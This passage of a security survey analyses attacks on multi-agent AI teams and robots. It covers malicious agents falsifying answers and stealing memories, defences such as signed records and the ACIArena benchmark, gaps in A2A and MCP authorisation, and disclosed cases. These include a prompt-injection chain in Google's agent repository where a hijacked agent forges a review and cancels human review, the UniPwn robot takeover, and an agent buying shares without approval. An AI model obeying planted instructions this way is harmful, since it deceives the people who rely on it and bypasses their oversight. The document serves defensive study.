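| Asks which model an agent uses | 66% | 52% |
| Asks for an agent's standing instructions | 1% | 33% |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and operators usually pay by the token.)

The rates count only the runs in which the malicious agent received the task. With gpt-6.1-sol, it received the task in about 70 per cent of runs, so a user of this team would have lost about 70 per cent of the correct answers, not all of them. The 7.7-fold increase depends on how much filler the researchers chose to add, which is limited only by how much text the model can take in. Because of that limit, they had to use less filler with Qwen.

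The 100 per cent failure rate is unsurprising, because any agent that can return the final answer can falsify it. Telling an honest agent to give the false answer is more interesting, because it hides which agent is responsible. This attack worked 86 per cent of the time with gpt-6.1-sol. In some of the failures, the honest agent noticed that the answer was false and gave the right one.

Stealing memories reduced accuracy only slightly, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything. With gpt-6.1-sol, accuracy was 91 per cent in a normal run, 90 per cent when the malicious agent questioned all of its colleagues, and 83 per cent when it questioned one.

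### A signed record of every step

Laws and colleagues designed a protocol that makes each agent answerable for what it did. It relies on signatures and on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing even one character of the text gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The protocol works like this:

1. The user writes the task and gives it a unique number, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it. The user addresses it to the first agent and signs it.
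2. That agent does its part, then writes a message that contains its result, the remaining work, the name of the next agent and a hash of the message it received.
3. It signs this message and sends it on, together with all the earlier ones.
4. The next agent checks the signatures and hashes. It also checks that the sender and receiver are on the user's list, that the task number, deadline and list are unchanged, that the steps are in order and on time, and that it hasn't already accepted the same step.
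5. If every check succeeds, it does its own part in the same way. The last agent signs the answer and returns it to the user with the whole record.

In symbols, the message at step $i$ is

$$m_i = \big(\text{ID},\ t_i,\ i,\ D,\ A_i,\ A_{i+1},\ Q_c,\ Q_r,\ P,\ H(m_{i-1})\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the time, $D$ the deadline, $A_i$ the sender and $A_{i+1}$ the receiver. $Q_c$ is the work the sender has completed, $Q_r$ is the work that remains, $P$ is the list of allowed agents and $H(m_{i-1})$ is the hash of the previous message. The sender signs $H(m_i)$.

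The hash links each message to what it was responding to, whereas a signature alone would show only who wrote it. Suppose an honest agent is asked whether a bridge can carry cars and signs the answer "yes". A malicious agent could attach that answer to a question about lorries, and the signature would still be valid. With the protocol, the answer contains a hash of the original question, which wouldn't match the question about lorries. Laws and colleagues prove that nobody can change an honest agent's messages, or the history that those messages refer to, without forging a signature or finding two texts with the same hash.

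The checks take milliseconds, while a normal task takes about 45 seconds with gpt-6.1-sol, so every agent can check the whole record at each step without much delay.

This lets agents catch four of the 13 attacks while the task is still running: rewriting the task, altering the record, padding the task with filler and claiming to be the coordinator. In the experiments, all four involved changing something that another party had signed. However, the researchers recorded the attacks on an undefended team and applied the checks afterwards. An attacker who knew about the protocol could put the filler or the false claim into the remaining work, which each agent is entitled to write, and the cryptographic checks would not detect either.

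### Finding the culprit afterwards

The other nine attacks follow the rules of the protocol, since an agent can sign a false answer as easily as a true one. To find the culprit, the user gives the record to an auditor, which first repeats the cryptographic checks and then has a language model read what each agent received, did and passed on. The model is given the attacker's possible aims, but not the specific attacks, and has to name one agent.

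Across all 13 attacks, the agents blamed included the malicious one 98 per cent of the time. The lowest rate was 83 per cent, for false intermediate results, which can look like honest mistakes. When a live check fails, the protocol blames both the sender and the receiver, for the same reason as the robots' blocklist, so half of the agents blamed in those cases are innocent. The reading stage takes about three seconds.

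The 98 per cent figure differs from a usual detection rate because the model is told that exactly one agent is malicious and that it must choose one even if none looks guilty. With four agents, a random guess would be right at least a quarter of the time. The study also doesn't test the auditor on runs without an attack, in which it would have to accuse an honest agent. Laws and colleagues intend users to call the auditor when they already suspect something. That is reasonable for wrong answers and large bills, but not for stolen memories, because a real user would probably never have called the auditor, even though it identified the thief every time in those tests.

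The protocol also assumes that malicious agents don't collude, whereas the proofs for W-MSR hold even if all the malicious agents work together. Two colluding neighbours could agree on a false account of what passed between them, and both sign it. The auditor's model identifies only one agent, so even a correct answer would miss an accomplice. The assumption of no collusion matters most for prompt injection, because a planted instruction that spreads may lead several fooled agents to pursue the same aim, much as if they had agreed on it.

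Another assumption is that messages between honest agents arrive unaltered. If an agent-in-the-middle changed a message, the receiver would reject it, but the protocol would blame the two honest agents at either end of the link.

A malicious agent can also split a task by sending different versions of the same step to two colleagues. If the auditor obtains both signed versions, it can prove which agent sent them. Honest agents may already have worked on both by then, and Laws and colleagues guarantee only that the auditor can detect such a split, not that the protocol prevents it. If an agent keeps the task until the deadline passes, the auditor can narrow the blame to two agents, but the user still gets no answer.

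For the nine attacks that agents can't catch as they happen, the harm is done before the audit. By then, the user has received the false answer, or the malicious agent has read the other agents' memories. An audit can help users exclude that agent from later tasks, and the risk of exclusion may deter an operator who wants repeat business. An audit does much less against someone who needs to succeed only once, for example by diverting a large payment. If a web page fooled an honest agent, excluding the agent leaves the page's author free to fool another.

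### Whether a defence works on another team

A defence that works on one team may fail on another. *ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test with 1,356 cases and six published agent systems. The attacks plant text in an agent's input, change an agent's role description or alter messages between agents. They are meant to make the team do something other than its task, to spoil its work or to steal data.

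An and colleagues tried six defences on three of these systems, using programming tasks:

- a detector, which classifies text as a likely injection or not;
- delimiters, which mark where outside text begins and ends;
- a "sandwich", which repeats the original task after the outside text;
- AGrail, in which a separate agent carries out safety checks;
- G-Safeguard, which cuts the links of agents that appear compromised;
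- ACI-Sentinel, the researchers' own method, which removes everything the task doesn't need after each agent's turn.

These are the attack success rates, first for making the team do something else and then for stealing data:

| Defence | AutoGen | AgentVerse | MetaGPT | AutoGen, theft | AgentVerse, theft | MetaGPT, theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 50% | 79% | 54% | 62% | 60% |
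| Detector | 96% | 53% | 91% | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| Delimiters | 96% | 50% | 67% | 44% | 60% | 60% |
| Sandwich | 80% | 33% | 10% | 60% | 58% | 72% |
| AGrail | 36% | 40% | 12% | 29% | 67% | 20% |
| G-Safeguard | 67% | 33% | 46% | 34% | 56% | 43% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 8% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 10% |

The effect of the sandwich defence, which repeats the task, varied with the system and the type of attack. On MetaGPT, it cut the success rate of attacks that spoil the team's work from 80 per cent to zero, but on AgentVerse the rate stayed at 60 per cent. It also made data theft more common on two of the three systems. An and colleagues explain that data-theft attacks hide the request for data inside the legitimate task, so the defence repeats that request too.

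Some defences reduced attacks mainly by preventing the team from doing its tasks. AGrail cut the success rate of attacks on MetaGPT from 79 to 12 per cent, but the share of tasks that MetaGPT solved without an attacker fell from 58 to 7 per cent. A team can also look safe because it performs poorly. In the benchmark's medical tasks with GPT-4o mini, attackers never got a system called CAMEL to do something other than its task, but CAMEL solved only 7 per cent of those tasks when nobody was attacking it. Peigné and colleagues found the same pattern with warnings. These results are a good reason to distrust any defence whose designers report only the attack success rate.

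ACI-Sentinel did best overall, though its designers tested it on their own benchmark. It filters out instructions that are unnecessary for the task, even if they don't look suspicious. It was much less successful against attacks that spoil the work. With the defence in place, these still succeeded 83 per cent of the time on AutoGen, and their success rate on AgentVerse rose from 60 to 74 per cent. A false step in a calculation is relevant to the task, so a filter for relevance would not normally remove it.

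Defences often rely on assumptions that don't hold for every team. G-Safeguard, for instance, was designed on the assumption that agents are identical and settle a question by majority vote, whereas the agents in these systems have different roles and build on one another's work. Changing the roles alone can affect whether an attack succeeds. When An and colleagues rewrote a team's role descriptions but kept its connections fixed, an attack that had almost always succeeded became largely ineffective.

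ACIArena provides less evidence about attackers who adapt, because it didn't tailor its attack texts to each defence, as a determined attacker would. A program made variations of each text, tried them on several agent systems and kept those that a judging model rated most harmful and least conspicuous. Paul and Nandy also used fixed texts, which they had refined against the team's written instructions but not against their four measures. They cite a review by Maloyan and Namiot of 78 studies, which found that attackers who adapt succeed more than 85 per cent of the time against leading defences. Low rates like 4.2 per cent would therefore probably rise as attackers adapted to a defence. Limiting agents' tools by role should resist such attackers better than classifiers do, because no wording gives an agent access to a tool that the infrastructure withholds.

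### What A2A and MCP authenticate

Operators who connect agents from different makers also depend on the protections that shared protocols support. Version 1.0 of A2A, one such protocol, came out in March 2026. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), it requires an agent to check a caller's right to see, cancel or follow a task, and it lets makers sign their agent cards. An agent can also pause a task and ask for authorisation. If the agent that assigned the task can't grant it, that agent can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person.

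In the earlier invoice example, the finance agent could have paused before paying, and the user could have refused. But A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. It also has no standard way to tie a credential to one task, so the user's permission for one payment might still work for the next. The protocol only forbids agents from assuming that an approval covers later messages.

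An A2A request doesn't name the operation it asks for, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text of the message. A security program placed between two agents therefore has no operation field to check and can't apply a simple rule such as "this caller may not make payments". AGNTCY suggests an extension in which callers declare the operation. The declaration could only reduce what a caller may do, so that callers couldn't gain permissions by claiming them. Nobody has registered such an extension. AGNTCY offers an identity service, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps in A2A, but it quotes the specification for the main ones.

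The identity of the person who made the original request is also missing. The A2A specification of May 2025 kept identity out of the messages and left it to the web connection that carries them. That connection identifies the program at the other end, which may be working for thousands of people. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon explains that its assistant passes questions to specialist agents, and that the right answer can depend on the user's role. Without the user's identity, the specialist would answer with the access rights of a service account.

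Eon's engineers put the user's name into a field meant for grouping related messages. The specialist agent extracts the name and reads the company's data with that user's own token. This works because Eon runs both agents. Another company's agent would not look for the name in that field and would have no basis for trusting it. Eon also wrote its own extension for provenance, because A2A did not carry enough information for a second person to check an answer. Eon still uses A2A version 0.3, but its engineer notes that version 1.0 has no dedicated place for the user's identity either.

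MCP handles connections between agents and tools. Its authorisation uses OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program act for a user with a limited token instead of the user's password. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes how the July revision tightened the authorisation rules. When an authorisation response names the server that issued it, the agent's software must check that name, and it must not reuse one server's credentials with another. These rules make it harder to pass off one server's permission as another's. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the revision as a response to earlier failures, including confused deputies.

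The rules don't cover everything behind the tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification warns that attackers can exploit servers that stand between an agent and another company's service. Stack Overflow's *is that allowed authentication and authorization in model context protocol* (2026) pointed out in January that the specification does not define how such a server identifies itself to that service. A payment tool might check the finance agent's token correctly but then contact the bank with a single company-wide key, so the bank could not tell which user or agent requested the payment. At least until the July revision, the specification also made authorisation optional and did not apply it to tools running on the agent's own computer.

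AGNTCY has outlined a credential that would fill most of these gaps, but does not issue it yet. The credential would be short-lived and would name the user, each agent in the chain, the task, the permitted action and what the action may affect. A service could use it to check that someone approved a payment. People would still have to judge whether the payment was a sensible way to carry out the user's original request, because that request is written in ordinary prose.

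## Weaknesses found in deployed robots and agent systems

An attacker's reach in a deployed product depends on the permissions the operator happened to grant, not on limits set by an experimenter, as in a laboratory test. Researchers who find a weakness in such a product usually tell its maker before publishing, so that the maker has time to fix it. Many of these weaknesses receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of known flaws.

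### A comment that summoned a second agent

Google develops its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can open an issue there to report a problem, or a pull request to propose a code change. In June 2026, agents were helping to handle both. The security company Pillar Security found that an outsider could use one of these agents to summon another (Lisichkin, 2026, *I'll Just Call You*).

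The first agent read incoming pull requests, labelled them and posted comments. The second, which ran on Google's Gemini model, reviewed code and carried out other requests. It started work only when someone with a trusted role in the repository, such as collaborator, posted a comment that began with its name.

The sorting agent posted its comments from an ordinary user account with collaborator status. An outsider could therefore open a pull request whose text caused the sorting agent to post a comment addressed to the second agent. The second agent would treat the comment as a collaborator's request and carry it out.

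Lisichkin tested this on a copy of the set-up, not in Google's repository. At first the sorting agent ignored the planted text, because its instructions told it to apply the project's guidelines for contributors. It complied when the text presented the comment as a step in those guidelines. The false error messages in control-flow hijacking also worked by appearing to help with the assigned task. Another researcher had already made the real agent post a phrase the researcher chose, which is some evidence that it was vulnerable too.

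The second agent held a token that let it edit other people's comments and manage reviews, but not change the code. Lisichkin worked out how an attacker could use this:

1. The attacker opens a pull request that mixes a real improvement with malicious code, and waits for a collaborator to ask for a review.
2. The attacker opens another pull request, which contains the planted text.
3. The hijacked agent rewrites the collaborator's comment on the first pull request, so that it seems to ask Gemini for the review.
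4. The agent posts an approval, cancels the request for a human reviewer and labels the change as approved.

A maintainer would then find a complete record of a review that never took place. Google said it did not pay a reward because a maintainer would still have to merge the change. Its panel does not reward reports in which the attacker also has to deceive a person. Google credited Pillar on a page of honourable mentions and tightened the repository's security.

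Google was right that the attack could not finish by itself, but it was designed to corrupt the information the maintainer would rely on. The human check would have protected the project if the maintainer reread the code, but much less if they trusted the approval.

### The second finding

The weekend after the first discovery, Google added two more agents to the repository. One analysed new issues, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted user posted a particular command. The analysing agent used the same collaborator account, so planted text in an issue could make it post the command.

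This time the agent at the end of the chain was more dangerous. Google filtered the commands the agent could run, but Lisichkin found three ways around the filter. An outsider could run any command on the agent's machine just by opening an issue. That machine held the collaborator account's long-lived token and a key to Google's cloud services. Pillar sent Google a video of an attack that copied the token to a server the researchers controlled.

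It is less clear what an attacker could have done with these credentials. Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether the token allowed direct changes to the main code. Google confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, but in a project it used only for managing GitHub. It also pointed out that code must go through an internal import and review before it reaches Google's own codebase.

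Pillar reported the first finding on 2 June and the second on 5 June. By 2 July Google had removed the workflows affected by the second finding, but the token still had broad permissions. Google confirmed a fix on 21 July. It had not decided on a reward for the second finding when Pillar published its account on 3 August.

### Why the trust check failed

Both of the more powerful agents checked which account had posted a comment. This check works for a human collaborator, who normally decides what to write, but an agent that reads text from strangers may write what a stranger wants. Google gave such an agent a collaborator's account, which created a confused deputy that anybody with a GitHub account could write to.

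As in the invoice example, every signature would have been valid, so the receiving agent needed a record that the request had started in an outsider's pull request. A simpler fix would have been for the powerful agents to ignore every comment written by another agent. Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions, and letting an agent start a more powerful one only after a check that planted text cannot forge.

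Pillar describes this as the first practical case of one agent attacking another in a real production system. Lisichkin's poster *I'll just call you*, presented at the hacking conference DEF CON, more cautiously calls it "one of the first documented" paths of this kind. The poster's claim is easier to defend because nobody can know what other companies have found and fixed in private.

### UniPwn and the shared key

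The Chinese company Unitree makes some of the most widely sold walking robots. Owners can connect a robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. In *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, Makris and Finisterre (2025) showed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could use this feature to take complete control of the robot. They called the attack UniPwn.

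Three mistakes together made the robots vulnerable. Every robot used the same encryption key, so anyone who extracted the key from one robot could communicate with all the others. Each robot also treated any device that sent a certain fixed word as an authorised user. The robots passed the network name and password to their operating systems without checking them, so an attacker could send a command instead.

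The flaw affected Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time. Makris said the researchers tried to warn the police before publication but got no answer.

The dates below come from the researchers, from IEEE Spectrum and from AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a second disclosure of the same flaw:

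| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April | Makris finds the flaw |
| 14 May | The researchers contact Unitree |
| Late May | Unitree creates an email address for security reports, but declines a demonstration in person |
| July | Makris publishes the encryption key |
| 20 July | Unitree replies that fixes could take "quarters or years" |
| 25 July | Unitree has stopped replying by about this date |
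| 20 September | The researchers publish the flaw and a working attack tool |
| 29 September | Unitree announces that it has completed most of the fixes and will release them soon |
| 7 October | AHA! confirms that recent updates do not fix the flaw |

Makris and Finisterre accuse Unitree of not engaging meaningfully. Their own timeline includes several replies over two months, so the company did respond, but slowly and unhelpfully. It seems to have improved since. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reported in December that Unitree had set up a security department, while two other Chinese robot makers, Deep Robotics and EngineAI, had not.

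### Whether one robot ever infected another

Makris and Finisterre call the flaw "completely wormable", meaning that an infected robot could search for others within range and infect them without human help. This is plausible because the robot has the radio and computer the attack needs, but the researchers' page does not report a test in which one robot infected another. It describes attacks from a laptop program and a phone app. AHA! presents the spread as a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker takes over a robot at a siege and walks it towards others.

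Other people have come closer to showing it. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, a hijacked robot used short-range wireless to infect another that was offline. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), the second robot was compromised in less than three minutes, and a hacked robot then punched a mannequin to the ground. The competitors had taken over the first robot by talking to its built-in AI agent, so at least the start of the attack differed from UniPwn.

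Both reports are second-hand, but the security company Darknavy has itself described a similar takeover. According to the summary of Qu's talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, the company's researchers use a single sentence to take control of a Unitree humanoid through its AI agent. The summary does not mention robots infecting each other. Qiao, the reporter, watched Qu take over a humanoid, which then rushed forward swinging its fist. This is good evidence that an attacker can take over one robot, but not that the infection can spread to others.

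The best-documented test came in August 2026, when the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a new attack on the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that a compromised G1 could use the attack against others within Bluetooth range, and that Laflamme tried it on two robots in one room. A test with two robots can show a single step of an infection, but not how far it would spread through a warehouse, where robots move in and out of range and may run different software.

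If such an infection spread, it would undermine most of the defences for robot teams. W-MSR needs a limit on the number of liars, and the token ledger needs an honest majority. An operator can justify these assumptions if an attacker has to capture robots one at a time. But in a team of identical robots with the same flaw, an attacker who can take over one can probably take over all of them.

### The state of the fixes

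By 2026 the G1 apparently no longer relied on one key for all robots. Laflamme's attack had to obtain the target robot's own key. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The service decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings, and a further error in the Bluetooth software gave full control.

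Unitree responded much better than it had to UniPwn. It added an ownership check to the cloud service within about two months of the report and paid Laflamme $5,000 for this attack and a separate one through the robot's chatbot. The errors in the robot itself take longer to fix. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any released firmware (the robot's built-in software) corrected them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue, lists versions up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable.

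The cloud check stops strangers from obtaining the key to someone else's robot, but an owner's account can still retrieve the owner's key. An attacker who broke into the account of a company with many G1s could presumably retrieve all their keys. No version that fixed the older flaw in the Go2, B2 and H1 is identified in these reports. The robotics security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that owners should turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that they would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

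### From one protocol to another

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin uses the term protocol pivoting for an attack that enters through one agent protocol, such as MCP, and does its damage through another, such as A2A. The researcher's own account, Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards. It gives four steps:

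1. An agent that uses MCP reads a planted instruction.
2. The instruction makes the agent call a tool that reaches an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent over A2A, and the second agent trusts it as a colleague.
4. The second agent deals with an outside service in the first agent's name.

A check designed for one protocol could miss this pattern, because each step looks normal to the program that handles it. The draft describes the pattern but does not report running the whole chain on any system. Mohiuddin tested a scanner for weak MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools, but only on servers built for the purpose. The draft leaves tests on real servers to future work.

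Mohiuddin has since found a real weakness that could serve as the second step. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases connects agents to databases and other services. The toolbox checked an agent's request to fetch something but then followed any redirect without checking where it led. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14540* credits Mohiuddin with the discovery and classifies the weakness as server-side request forgery, a long-known web security error. An attacker who could influence the agent's request could make the toolbox contact systems inside the operator's network that an outsider could not reach directly.

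The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and had a severity score of 8 out of 10. Google fixed it in version 1.5.0, according to Antipov (2026) in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*. The Russian headline translates as "AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through MCP's trusted connections", but the CVE record does not describe one agent infecting another.

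Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Mohiuddin found the same type of error in MCP servers run or published by Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and that all five fixed it. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal government servers still had unresolved findings in October, including one that handles claims by military veterans.

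Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would make this mistake, and regards the five cases as confirmation. They do show that the mistake is common. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, and only one checked the address against a list. But programmers also make this mistake in ordinary web software, so the cases don't show that agent protocols cause it. None of the cases demonstrates an attack that crosses from MCP to A2A. *The scary part isn't "new AI," it's old trust mistakes* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on Ars Technica's coverage, notes that experts disagreed about whether protocol pivoting is a new kind of attack or prompt injection with additional steps.

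An earlier demonstration, from late 2025, used only A2A. This protocol lets two agents exchange several messages during one task, and the user may see only the final answer. PECB Insights describes how a malicious agent used such an exchange to question a financial assistant, which revealed its settings, available tools and earlier conversations with the user. In a second test, the malicious agent got the assistant to buy shares without the user's approval. Because the attacker could adapt each message to the assistant's last reply, the attack is harder to detect than fixed planted text. But it works only if the victim's assistant starts working with a malicious agent.

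Attackers can also use tool descriptions as a channel. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts an attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. A server that offered a random fact of the day later changed its tool's description. The new description included instructions for the agent to send the user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker through a legitimate WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

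### Shared identity, missing checks and excess privilege

These weaknesses have similar causes, in different proportions:

| Weakness | Shared identity | Missing check | Excess privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's repository | An agent had a collaborator's account | Where a request began | Agents open to outsiders' text could reach powerful credentials |
| UniPwn | All robots had the same key | Who was connecting | Wi-Fi set-up could run any command |
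| 2026 attack on the G1 | None | Who owned the robot | Wi-Fi set-up could run any command |
| MCP Toolbox | Requests came from the operator's own server | Where a redirection led | The server could reach internal systems |

Ordinary authentication would have stopped UniPwn, because the attacker had no right to connect, but it would not have protected Google's repository, where every agent used its own valid credentials. Fixing only one cause may not be enough, as the 2026 attack on the G1 shows. Unitree had apparently replaced the shared key with individual ones, but then gave those keys to anyone who requested them.

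Some MCP servers had more basic problems with authentication. In two versions of the Toolbox, callers without credentials could use protected tools if the operator had enabled an older interface, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14537* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14541* (2026) describes another flaw, in which the Toolbox accepted any valid Google login token, even one issued for an unrelated program, if the operator had not specified which application the token must be for.

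Excess privilege contributed to all four cases in the table, and reducing it would have limited the damage even if the attacker got in. In *AI agents as attack pivots*, Schneider (2026) points out that agents can connect systems that their operator meant to keep separate, and that an attacker can use these connections without stealing a password. In Google's repository, the sorting agent could do little more than label and comment, but a comment was enough to trigger a more powerful agent.

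### What a disclosure can show

A working demonstration doesn't show how often attackers use a weakness, and the people who publish it often benefit from alarm. Pillar, for example, sells security for AI systems. Rescana, another security company, published an article about the 2026 G1 flaws under the headline *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*. Yet CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) records that the Bluetooth flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Attackers may still have used it, particularly since robot owners may not know how to look for an intruder.

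The makers have the opposite incentive. About a week after Unitree announced that it had completed most of its fixes, AHA! found that recent updates had not fixed UniPwn. Google's assessment of its repository relied partly on an internal review process that outsiders cannot inspect.

Incident counts can also include attacks that took place only in a demonstration. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of harm caused by AI. Its AI-generated entry on the Google case, *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, calls the harm "not merely potential but demonstrated by the described attack paths". According to Lisichkin's account, however, Google's safeguards prevented the weaknesses from compromising the repository.

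Counts of disclosures mostly reflect how hard researchers are looking. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days in July. CloudSEK, a security company, counted more than 30 CVE numbers related to MCP in January and February 2026. Neither figure shows how many products the researchers examined without finding flaws. The counts also depend on which products researchers choose. Mayoral-Vilches explained that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain, so the long list of flaws doesn't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than more expensive ones.

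A scan of many systems is more informative because it shows what share of them may have a weakness. BlueRock Security examined more than 7,000 MCP servers and found that 36.7 per cent might be open to server-side request forgery. CloudTweaks (2026) cautions that this figure applies to one pattern in one collection of servers and is not an industry-wide rate. The figure also measures how many servers might be exposed to attack, not how many were attacked.

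SmarterArticles cites a report by the security company Check Point that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of the prompts the company observed. This figure depends on who the company's customers are and how its detector works, and it may include researchers' tests. GCVE's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025) gives a forecast from October 2026 of about a 1 per cent chance that somebody would exploit one of the UniPwn flaws in the following 30 days. The forecast comes from a general model of software flaws, which may not suit an attack that requires standing near a robot.

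Publishing a flaw can also change the risk. Makris and Finisterre released a working tool while the robots were still vulnerable, which put pressure on Unitree but also meant attackers didn't have to write their own. Other people were trying prompt injections in Google's repository before Pillar published anything, and Pillar gave Google a log of their attempts. At least one attempt came from another researcher. The log shows that people had noticed the agents and were testing them, but it doesn't show how many meant harm.

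## Attacks carried out on systems in use

In early 2000, a man in Queensland, Australia, used a radio to pose as part of the network that controlled a district's sewers. This is still one of the best-documented attacks through a working system's communication channels, because the criminal trial made much of the technical evidence public.

### The sewers of Maroochy Shire

Maroochy Shire had 142 sewage pumping stations. Each had a small computer that started and stopped the pumps, sent alarms, and exchanged radio messages with other stations and a central computer. Each station identified itself by a number in its messages, and the system did not check that the number was genuine.

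Vitek Boden had spent about two years supervising the installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, asked the council for a job, and learned in January that he would not get one. Pumps then began to stop when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it.

Abrams and Weiss reconstruct the attack from the court case in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Boden drove around the area with a two-way radio, a laptop and a pumping-station computer that belonged to Hunter Watertech. The laptop ran the contractor's configuration program, which let him give the pumping-station computer any station's number, send false data under that number and change the settings of real stations.

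The council first suspected faults in the new system. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) explains that the network kept no logs, so Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software without knowing what was wrong, and the faults continued. The company then began recording all radio traffic. An employee, Mr Yager, traced the disruptive messages to station 14, but when he went there, the station was working properly and showed no sign of tampering. He changed its number to 3, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false.

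On 16 March he exchanged messages with the false station and blocked it for a while. His own computer then briefly lost access to the network, and the intruder came back as station 1. Renumbering had protected one station's identity but did not stop the intruder from using another's.

As the faults got worse, the council sent workers to run the pumps by hand. They could not keep up, and on 26 March a station overflowed, sending about 800,000 litres of raw sewage through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars on repairs, cleaning and security, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than 500,000. The number of faults did not return to normal until October, more than five months after the last intrusion.

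Abrams and Weiss count at least 46 trips between 28 February and 23 April on which Boden sent commands. On the last evening, an intruder posing as station 4 disabled the alarms at four pumping stations. Police stopped Boden's car at about 10 pm and found a pumping-station computer set to number 4, a radio tuned to the network's frequencies, and a laptop whose configuration program was last used at 9:31 pm. Abrams and Weiss's overview describes a chance traffic stop, but their detailed account says that Boden was already under surveillance. The detailed account is more convincing because it follows the court case.

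A jury found Boden guilty on 30 counts, including 27 of misusing a computer and one of causing serious environmental harm, and he was sentenced to two years in prison. According to Queensland Judgments, a database of court decisions, the appeal court set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 but did not reduce the sentence. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2003.

Part of the trial concerned who had sent the messages. Boden argued that malfunctions or the council's own staff could have caused some of them, and pointed to three identical messages sent on the same day under the numbers 0, 99 and 4. The prosecution blamed him only for the one sent under number 4. Two engineers testified that the other two came from people trying to repair the damage. The numbers alone could not identify the sender, since anyone with the right equipment could use any of them. Other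 evidence linked Boden to the attacks. For example, the times when the laptop had started up and shut down fitted the intrusions in Yager's log.

The most important missing safeguard was authentication. The attack worked because the stations obeyed any radio that sent commands in the right format. If each station had held its own secret key, Boden could not have impersonated station 14, then 1, then 4 by typing a new number. Abrams and Weiss found no security defences at all, and the omissions they list range from staff training to record-keeping.

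Even so, Boden had a stolen station computer, which would have contained a genuine key, so the operator would also have had to notice the theft and cancel that key. Abrams and Weiss accept that someone with his knowledge might have defeated good controls.

### Commands that anyone could send

On 17 December 2016, attackers cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour by opening circuit breakers at a transmission substation. The security company ESET named the attackers' malware Industroyer. In attacks on Ukraine's grid a year earlier, people had taken over the operators' screens and clicked on the breakers to open them. Industroyer sent the commands itself, using four communication standards that grid equipment already used.

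Engineers had designed those standards for closed networks of trusted machines, and the versions in common use did not require proof of who had sent a command. The attackers still had to break into the utility's network, but once inside, they did not need to exploit a flaw in the equipment that controlled the breakers, because it was working as designed.

Industroyer also contained a tool for disabling the grid's protective relays. The security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers expected staff to restore power by hand while the relays were off, which could have caused lasting physical damage. The tool failed, apparently because of programming errors, which simulated grid attacks usually leave out. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

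The attack on Polish trains did not require breaking into any system. Many trains in Poland carry a radio receiver that applies the emergency brakes when it detects a fixed sequence of three tones. The sequence is public, and a cheap transmitter can send it. On the evening of 25 August 2023, somebody sent it in the north-west of the country, and about 20 trains stopped. More false signals followed that weekend, and some of the transmissions included the Russian national anthem. Nobody was hurt, and trains were running again within hours. Police arrested two Polish men.

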